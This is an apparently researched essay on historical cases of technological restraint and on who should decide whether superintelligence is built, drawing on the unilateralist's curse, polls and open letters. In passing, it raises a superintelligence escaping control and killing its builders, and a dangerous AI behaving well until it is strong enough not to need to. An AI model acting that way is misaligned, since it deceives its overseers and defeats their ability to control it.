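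Under the same memorandum, the United States renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept a stockpile to deter other countries and retaliate against them. The contrast with biological weapons suggests that military value mattered a great deal. American planners doubted that germs would work predictably in battle, and they already had nuclear weapons for deterrence.

According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty banning them. American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

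At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40–50 facilities, including plants that could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Many of the institutes belonged to Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the programme's full scale emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

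Exposure did not quickly end the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to open military sites to visitors, but talks on how to do so had collapsed by 1996. *Biological Weapons Convention* reports that in 2021 the US State Department formally assessed for the first time that Russia maintained an offensive programme. CBW Events (2026) lists an August 2026 meeting at which members of the treaty were still discussing how to verify compliance.

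The United States also gave the Soviet Union a reason to doubt the American refusal. After November 1969 and until 1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. Even so, a country that wants others to follow its example should not lead them to believe that it is secretly continuing its programme.

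The Soviet Union was certain to build the weapons even if the United States abstained. The United States could accept this because it lost little by abstaining. Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. But an AI developer that stopped while its rivals continued would lose customers and perhaps its business.

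### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species, known as recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
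- Linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The letter asked scientists only to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It asked them to defer certain other experiments until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, though it acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". It also called for an international meeting early the next year to review progress.

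Many scientists protested, but the pause "was universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required stronger precautions, which ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

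American politicians proposed laws on the subject, but none passed. But the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. As researchers gained experience, they found that the dangers were minimal. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the revised guidelines of December 1978 suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

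Paul Berg, who led the 1974 appeal, had already tried stopping alone. His group at Stanford began its own pause in 1971, but *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how rapid breakthroughs overtook it. In one, Janet Mertz, a student in the group, discovered that a particular enzyme leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, which made joining DNA much simpler. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had gone ahead. The joint pause succeeded where Berg's own had failed, but it required much less than a permanent refusal. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, and waiting a few more months did not stop anyone from profiting from them later.

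### Gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Biologists call this gain-of-function research, because the virus gains an ability. Two teams had alarmed other scientists in 2011 by making bird flu spread between ferrets, and accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 renewed the alarm.

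The definition caused trouble from the start. The pause affected 21 existing projects, and the NIH later let ten continue. Virologists complained that the definition covered work with an obvious medical purpose, such as adapting the MERS virus to infect mice in order to test treatments. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals case by case. The new rules applied to a narrower group of pathogens, those likely to be highly contagious and highly virulent in humans, and exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of natural outbreaks.

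The narrower definition led to the opposite complaint after COVID-19 appeared, when American politicians accused the NIH of having funded gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. The NIH replied that the experiments had not met the definition because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people, but the politicians could also be right under a broader definition.

A May 2025 executive order returned to a broad definition. It covers research on any infectious agent or toxin that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or helping it evade vaccines. The order ended federal funding for such work in "countries of concern", including China, and suspended it elsewhere until the White House produced a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in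 September 2025 without one.

The US government pays for so much biological research that it can stop a whole line of work by refusing to fund it. It still has not found a definition that stops the dangerous experiments without also stopping useful ones. Its refusal doesn't bind private or foreign funders.

### Mirror life

The most recent refusal concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance.

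In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe. They asked funders to state that they would not support the work. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require large investments.

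They did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists still disagree about where the work should stop between making a molecule and making an organism. One disputed case is a mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, which would greatly help drug developers but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. The call is not legally binding. No laboratory is known to have made a mirror organism, but this is weak evidence that the refusal works, because nobody can make one yet.

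### Technologies with a large reward

These four cases involved limited commercial rewards. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* instead looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot. To qualify, an actor must have passed up substantial value because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. Jeffrey Heninger has completed three studies for the project, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises the value forgone:

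- Geoengineering: $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power: $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Human challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines: $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) is about a form of geoengineering in which fine particles are sprayed into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This would cost only $1–10 billion a year. Scientists hardly published on the subject until 2006, when the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, government funders rarely supported it, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal.

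Opponents of these experiments point out that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but researchers can't show this without experiments, so the restraint partly sustains itself. But it is easy to break on a small scale. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. A few balloons don't cool the planet, so large-scale restraint has held.

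The trillions are a benefit to the whole world, and no single decision-maker turned them down. AI Impacts estimates the net gain to a large country at about $10 billion a year and considers the gain to oil companies marginal.

Nuclear power shows how much refusals can vary between countries. The companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reports that France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy shut its four plants by 1990 after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected new ones in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its plants, and it shut the last one in 2023. Closing half of the plants raised operating costs by about $1.6 billion a year and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

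The United States never banned nuclear power, but reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because safety rules became stricter and kept changing during construction. AI Impacts estimates what the country lost as a result. If nuclear plants replaced coal for 20% of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, and each megawatt-hour were $20 cheaper, the country would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would save hardly any money and about 2,000 lives. The coal figures are high estimates, because by 2022 the switch would have had to replace all American coal power, which supplied only 20% of the country's electricity.

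*Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* offers a different explanation: nuclear power never became much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries improved enormously. The two explanations are compatible, because strict rules led companies to build fewer plants and so learn less about building them cheaply. Once solar power became cheap, giving up nuclear power required less sacrifice.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, since they take about two months and the ordinary trials took four. That would have saved the United States alone $0.8–1.8 trillion, if the pandemic's estimated American cost of $10–22 trillion is spread evenly over 25 months. A simple comparison of deaths before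 and after the vaccines puts the American lives saved at 20,000, while spreading all the deaths evenly puts them at 90,000–110,000.

These estimates are probably too high. They assume that researchers had finished preparing by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. But AI Impacts itself says preparation takes at least eight months, so the work would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. A faster version, which AI Impacts calls very speculative, skips most of the preparation and exposes volunteers directly to sick people.

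The explanation for the delay is more convincing. In the United States, a review board must approve any medical experiment on people. If a trial kills a volunteer, the public blames the board that approved it, but hardly anyone blames a board for the deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more in profit by launching two months earlier, but the boards would not have shared in it. Challenge trials remain legal and are becoming more common, though PharmaVoice reports that only about 30 begin each year, or 2% of infectious disease trials.

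AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from the three studies. Social norms can be strong enough to stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists have the most influence while a technology is new. Preventing a technology's use also slows its development, because manufacturers don't get the practice that would make it cheaper. Disasters shape opinion for decades, though not always sensibly. According to the post, its wording sounds more confident than its author is.

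### Which conditions recur

| Case | Who refused what | How long it held | What preserved or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, United States | The government gave up all biological warfare but kept defensive research | Since 1969 | Low military value, later reinforced by a treaty |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | The government promised the same by treaty | Never | Secrecy and a lack of inspections |
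| Recombinant DNA | Scientists deferred two types of experiment | Seven months, until Asilomar | Safety rules replaced the pause |
| Gain-of-function research | The US government stopped funding work on three groups of viruses | 2014–2017, with a broader suspension from 2025 | Case-by-case review replaced the first pause |
| Mirror life | Scientists called for nobody to create mirror organisms | Since 2024 | Nobody can make one yet |
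| Geoengineering | Scientists and funders withheld support for outdoor experiments | For decades, with small breaches | Scientific disapproval and local campaigns |
| Nuclear power | Italy and Germany closed their plants | Since 1990 and 2023 | Public fear after accidents, and other sources of power |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Review boards and regulators held back early trials | Until ordinary trials had succeeded | Boards' fear of blame |

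Restraint is easier when few people have to agree. The 1974 appeal worked in a small field where almost everyone depended on the same funder. But the Soviet programme shows that small numbers are not enough. It also helps if outsiders can see a violation. Nobody can secretly build a commercial nuclear power plant, but a biological weapons factory can look much like a vaccine factory.

Whether restraint lasts may depend more on a technology's having low military value than on how few countries can build it or how hard it is to hide. In October 1949, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Only a few countries could have built one, and its tests would have been hard to hide, but President Harry Truman ordered the work to proceed three months later. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and he feared that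 it would build the hydrogen bomb first.

Most of the lasting refusals also left people with a substitute. The United States had nuclear weapons, Germany and Italy had other ways of generating electricity, and ordinary trials still produced COVID-19 vaccines. Early stigma helps because nobody has yet built a business or a career on the technology. Geoengineering researchers faced disapproval before they had an industry to defend them. Nuclear power became unpopular only after governments had built many plants, and some of those plants are still running. Nuclear weapons still exist after decades of stigma, even though some investors refuse to finance them.

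These cases can't show how much each condition contributes, because several conditions usually occur together. AI Impacts also collects only technologies that people resisted, so its list can't show how often restraint fails. To test whether having few actors or early stigma makes restraint last, researchers would have to find every case with those conditions, including those where restraint failed. The hydrogen bomb would be one such failure, and human germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, might be another. *Trust in Science* compares scientists' call for a ban on germline editing with the 1974 appeal, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. In 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

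The record may also be biased in the opposite direction, because people may give up a dangerous idea so early that no historian hears of it. AI Impacts also lists about a dozen cases that it has not investigated, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some of these may have failed only because they were poor investments, in which case they would be weak evidence about restraint.

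### How well the comparison fits AI

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity is good at slowing technologies down. The United States strictly regulates drugs, housing and nuclear power, and every state licenses hairdressers. The authors think many such rules do more harm than good, and that it would be absurd to obstruct medicine and energy but not a technology that would kill everyone. Their proposed ban would still allow existing chatbots, as well as medical AI under supervision.

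Most of these examples are rules that slow an industry down, which is much easier than stopping it. Drug companies accept years of testing because approval lets them sell the drug and because their competitors must wait too. Their acceptance is still a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a very profitable industry can operate under strict controls. A reader commenting on *What we’ve learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* adds that drug regulators, unlike most others, control the research as well as the finished product. A funder worried about what happens during AI training needs the same kind of control.

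Sceptics answer that none of the earlier technologies offered comparable profit. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, whereas nuclear power's benefits are much harder to realise. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty about who could have captured the value. It expects companies to capture value more easily from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering.

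The sums involved support the sceptics. Not pursuing geoengineering costs a large country about $10 billion a year, and closing half its reactors cost Germany less than $2 billion a year in operating expenses. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is larger than either sum. The company still makes an operating loss, but investors are clearly willing to fund it for the returns they expect later. No refusal in the table held against private investment on that scale.

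AI meets some of the other conditions. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and their data centres are easy to see, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a new model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. AI's military value makes restraint harder, because armed forces already want it. For many purposes, people could keep using today's models as a substitute for new ones. General-purpose AI already has a large industry behind it, so it is too late for early stigma to prevent it. Scientists might still stigmatise narrower work, such as AI that improves itself without human approval, though developers have begun investing in that too.

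AI Impacts looks for people who gave up a benefit to protect somebody else, but AI should be easier to refuse in one respect, because a superintelligence that escaped control could kill its builders too. Anyone who believed this would have a selfish reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the main obstacle is that people don't understand the threat. But some developers already warn of it and carry on because they fear their rivals.

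AI may also require a more complete refusal than earlier technologies did. AI Impacts observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so someone worried about nuclear waste would think two power plants about twice as bad as one. Germany could therefore reduce the danger by closing its own plants, even while France kept running more than 50 reactors. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a refusal that left one developer free to build it might do little more than delay the danger.

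## How to choose who decides

Today each developer decides whether its next model is safe enough to build, and each investor decides whether to fund it. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer that can find a willing investor. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this arrangement goes wrong even if everyone involved is honest and wants the best for humanity.

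### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten parties could each build a technology that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one of them builds it, which is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If the ten vote instead, and building the technology requires a majority, at least six of them have to make the same mistake, which has about a 0.015% chance of happening.

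The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block a good technology. If ten parties each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

| Approvals needed out of ten | Chance of approving a harmful technology | Chance of blocking a good one |
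|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 7 | 0.0009% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the technology is as likely to be harmful as good, and approving a harmful one is 99 times as bad as blocking a good one. The rule with the lowest expected loss then requires seven approvals, only one more than a bare majority. Requiring unanimity is much worse even then, because it blocks so many good technologies.

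AI developers probably don't make errors independently, however, since they use similar methods and read the same research. Suppose that a flaw in a shared safety test has a 5% chance of misleading all ten at once, and that separate mistakes bring each developer's total chance of error to 10%. The chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 45%, but the chance that a majority does rises from 0.015% to about 5%. A vote therefore can't prevent a mistake that all the developers share, though it still protects against one developer's odd judgement.

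In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each party's estimate of the technology's value is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each party has a 16% chance of getting a positive estimate, and with four parties there is about a 50% chance that at least one does. A party that understands this should ask what the technology is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. If true values vary as much as the errors and average zero, it should go ahead only when its estimate is above 0.54 with two parties, or above 1 with four. The online essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore rejects the idea that the curse applies even to agents who allow for their own fallibility. But the model doesn't account for developers who profit from building the technology and so have a reason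 to overestimate its value.

In an episode from 1939 that resembles the AI race, one man's estimate of a rival was enough to start Britain's atomic project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he did harm.

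"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone on behalf of a group become less willing to do so. They could pool their evidence, follow existing laws or hold a vote. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias toward acting, though that person could still be wrong.

Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among those able to build the technology is easy to organise, but it leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the technology dangerous. In AI, only the frontier developers would vote, and every company and scientist that had stayed out of frontier development for this reason would be excluded. So would the millions of people whom the result affects.

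Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. But people may just be more likely to remember the mavericks who were right. More importantly, societies survived the mistakes of those who were wrong, so this history is weak evidence about a technology with which a single mistake would be fatal.

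### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best, for their own models | Severe, since their revenue depends on continuing | To owners and courts | Over their own work only |
| Their employees | Nearly as good | Pay, and often shares | To their employer | Can withhold labour if many act together |
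| Outside scientists | Good on methods, limited on unreleased models | Smaller, though some want jobs or grants from developers | To other scientists | None |
| Investors | Mostly what companies disclose | Severe, if they already own shares | To their clients | Can withhold new money |
| Elected governments | Depends on advisers and disclosure | Military advantage and economic growth | To voters | Strong, within their borders |
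| International bodies | Depends on what members share | Rivalry among members | Indirect, through governments | Whatever members grant |
| The public | Little technical knowledge | Would share both the benefits and the harm | To nobody | Mainly through elections |

AI companies know the most about their models, but they also have the most to lose from stopping. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026). Letting a company's board or outside evaluators decide can reduce the conflict of interest, but neither can stop a rival company from going ahead.

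Governments can stop a company, but their judgement may differ from the voters'. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the poll the article reports, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Voters can punish a president for this only at an election, and a developer can train several models between elections.

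One way to deal with these weaknesses is to divide the decision. Scientists with access to the developers' evidence are best placed to answer the technical question of whether a system has a 1% or a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Whether to accept that chance depends on whose lives count and how much people value the benefits. Machine learning experts have no special authority over those questions, so an elected government has a better claim to settle them.

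### The superintelligence statement

The October 2025 statement against superintelligence divides the decision in much this way. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the statement. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

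Such different people can agree partly because the statement is so short. It names nobody to certify that either condition has been met. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reports that one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A regulator could apply Russell's version to one developer's safety case at a time, whereas the statement itself calls for a prohibition on the whole line of work until scientists broadly agree.

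Requiring two conditions instead of one stops more unsafe systems but also blocks more safe ones. If each condition had a 10% chance of passing an unsafe system and a 10% chance of failing a safe one, and the errors were independent, an unsafe system would pass both conditions 1% of the time and a safe system would fail at least one 19% of the time. In practice, the public bases its view of safety partly on what scientists say, so the errors are not independent and the second condition adds less protection than in this example.

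To certify a scientific consensus, a government could survey researchers or appoint a panel. Either way, somebody has to decide which scientists count and how many must agree. Suppose nine in ten AI researchers had to put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction below 10%. The 2023 AI Impacts survey would not have met that standard, since between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. But many AI researchers work for developers or hope to, so a later survey might meet it because the profession's interests had changed rather than the evidence. A panel of scientists without such ties would avoid this problem, but its members would have less experience with the largest models.

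The policy writer Dean Ball was among the statement's sharpest critics. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that Ball thought the statement counterproductive and would have stayed silent if it had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about the demand for safety first because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. This problem is serious because scientists learn about the safety of powerful models largely by studying them. A strict ban could therefore prevent the research that would justify lifting it, much as opposition to outdoor experiments has done in geoengineering.

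Simeon, another participant in the debate, answered that developers can prove a system safe before they build it. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept reducing the risk to an acceptable level. His standard is more realistic, but somebody has to decide what level is acceptable, and the statement gives no number.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, defended the lack of detail by arguing that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. Tegmark's comparison justifies signing the statement, since a movement can agree on an aim before it drafts a law. But a funder that adopted the statement's wording as its policy would not know when to resume funding.

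One reader of Mowshowitz's post objects to the condition of public support, asking whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever met both conditions, given that new technologies so often cause moral panics. Most of them spread without anyone asking the public for permission, so it's unclear from history whether the public would have refused. The answer may also depend on how public support is measured, since a legislature, a referendum and an opinion poll might give different results.

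### What polls can certify

Americans answer questions about the pace of AI very consistently. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults said so in February, and the Los Angeles Times reports 64% for a similar question in October. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, voters preferred careful development by about four to one over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

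Support for a ban depends much more on how the question is asked. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban to no rules, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban.

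| Poll | When and whom | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead | About 80% to 20% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 63%, 19% and 2%, with 16% unsure |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October 2026, US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
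| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025, US adults | An immediate pause until proven safe | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same | Mandatory standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |

The AI Policy Institute found the same effect with data centres. 57% of voters preferred a ban when the alternative was a local data centre under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the data centre would have mandatory safeguards. Yet 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it, which is close to the superintelligence statement. These answers are consistent if most voters want AI to continue under conditions. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) likewise found that Americans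 want to slow development but not stop it. A government that wanted to certify public support could still get the answer it preferred by choosing which alternative the poll offered.

The polls are less consistent on who should decide. Fox News found voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president. Although voters disagreed about which part of government should decide, 61% chose one of the three government options, almost the same as the 62% in the AI Policy Institute's survey who preferred government-led standards to company-led ones.

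The polls also differ on which age group is more concerned. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's pace than people over 60. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, 41% of those under 35 said they were more concerned, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. The different questions may explain part of this gap between the polls, as may the institute's use of online panels that people volunteer to join.

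A citizens' assembly might measure considered support better than a poll. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, have them question experts from several sides for days or weeks, and then ask them to vote. Members learn about the downsides of a ban before they vote, whereas someone answering a poll may never have heard of a frontier model. However, whoever picks the experts can bias the result, and a national assembly, like all these polls of Americans, would consult only one country about a risk to everyone.

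### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking Washington to support work on tools for a slowdown. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. The signatories do not ask for a slowdown now, but they warn that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

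The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
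| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Four per cent of the staff could not stop these companies by resigning, though senior researchers signed at a higher rate and would be harder to replace. The signatories also want different things, and agree only on having the option to pause. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wants the world to be able to enact even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy promises to fight any permanent pause.

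The letter is weak evidence that employees will restrain their employers, because the employers support it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Axios reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went through the letter clause by clause and thought it far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once. He would have written in the letter that society may need to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agrees with him but thinks many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop".

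Letters from employees can be powerful when addressed to management. One reader of Mowshowitz's post recalls that OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back after the board dismissed him, and expects a letter about US government policy to achieve less. Another reader, who sometimes advises policymakers, says letters about policy give officials political cover to act. Mowshowitz expects employees to lose leverage over time. Automating AI research would speed this up, since a company that can replace its researchers has less reason to fear losing them.

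Employees may be more useful as sources of information than as decision-makers. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said people like themselves were "among the few people who can hold" the companies accountable. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. If a government relies on developers to report the dangers of their own technology, it needs current and former employees to be able to speak, whoever makes the final decision.

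### Workers whose jobs AI threatens

Workers outside the AI companies far outnumber those inside. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that these outside workers offer the most effective route to a lasting ban on advanced AI. They count a temporary ban as lasting if it is long enough to matter.

Sterri and Skjelbred start from a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents to build support for a ban. They doubt that letting accidents happen for this purpose is permissible. They also doubt that it would work, because companies could describe a small accident as a fixable fault, a very large one might come too late, and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to.

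They argue that job losses are harder to explain away. If AI displaces workers quickly in many countries, people will see a shared threat rather than a personal failure to retrain. Trade unions already have members, money and international links, and small businesses might join them. Together they could force governments to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens jobs, which would also stop the systems that threaten humanity. If the losses come slowly, workers will find new jobs, governments will buy off discontented workers, and the movement will not form.

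Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that, in the short run, people who fear extinction might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but defend it by noting that society usually permits firms to replace workers with machines. But a firm that automates does not normally aim to make workers angry enough to serve somebody else's cause. The strategy would also require some campaigners to speed up automation while others organised its victims. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the strategy could defeat itself if this became known.

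They also consider that unemployed specialists might misuse AI, and that economic turmoil could bring authoritarian governments to power or raise the risk of war. AI could also become dangerous before it has replaced many workers, but they answer that mass automation should come first because developers need commercial products to keep investors paying. Anthropic's dependence on revenue partly supports this. However, a developer can use its best models for its own research before selling them, and investors have already funded developers that lose money.

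The less manipulative part of their argument has better support. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Campaigners could unite these groups without making anyone's unemployment worse, but they would still have to prevent a deal that compensates workers and lets the research continue.

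### The danger of a body that can forbid

All of these groups would eventually have to persuade governments, and a ban has to cover every country able to build a superintelligence. Ball and Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that such a ban would require a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which they considered worse. The organisation could favour its members' companies or extend the ban long after the danger had passed. In the worst case, it could keep the technology for itself and stop anyone else from building it, so a body that may only enforce the ban is much less dangerous than one that may also build superintelligence.

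The writer Scott Alexander replied by asking why even the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Simeon replied that countries ban unsafe technologies all the time without centralising power. Mowshowitz argues that one can oppose building superintelligence as soon as possible without endorsing a world authority.

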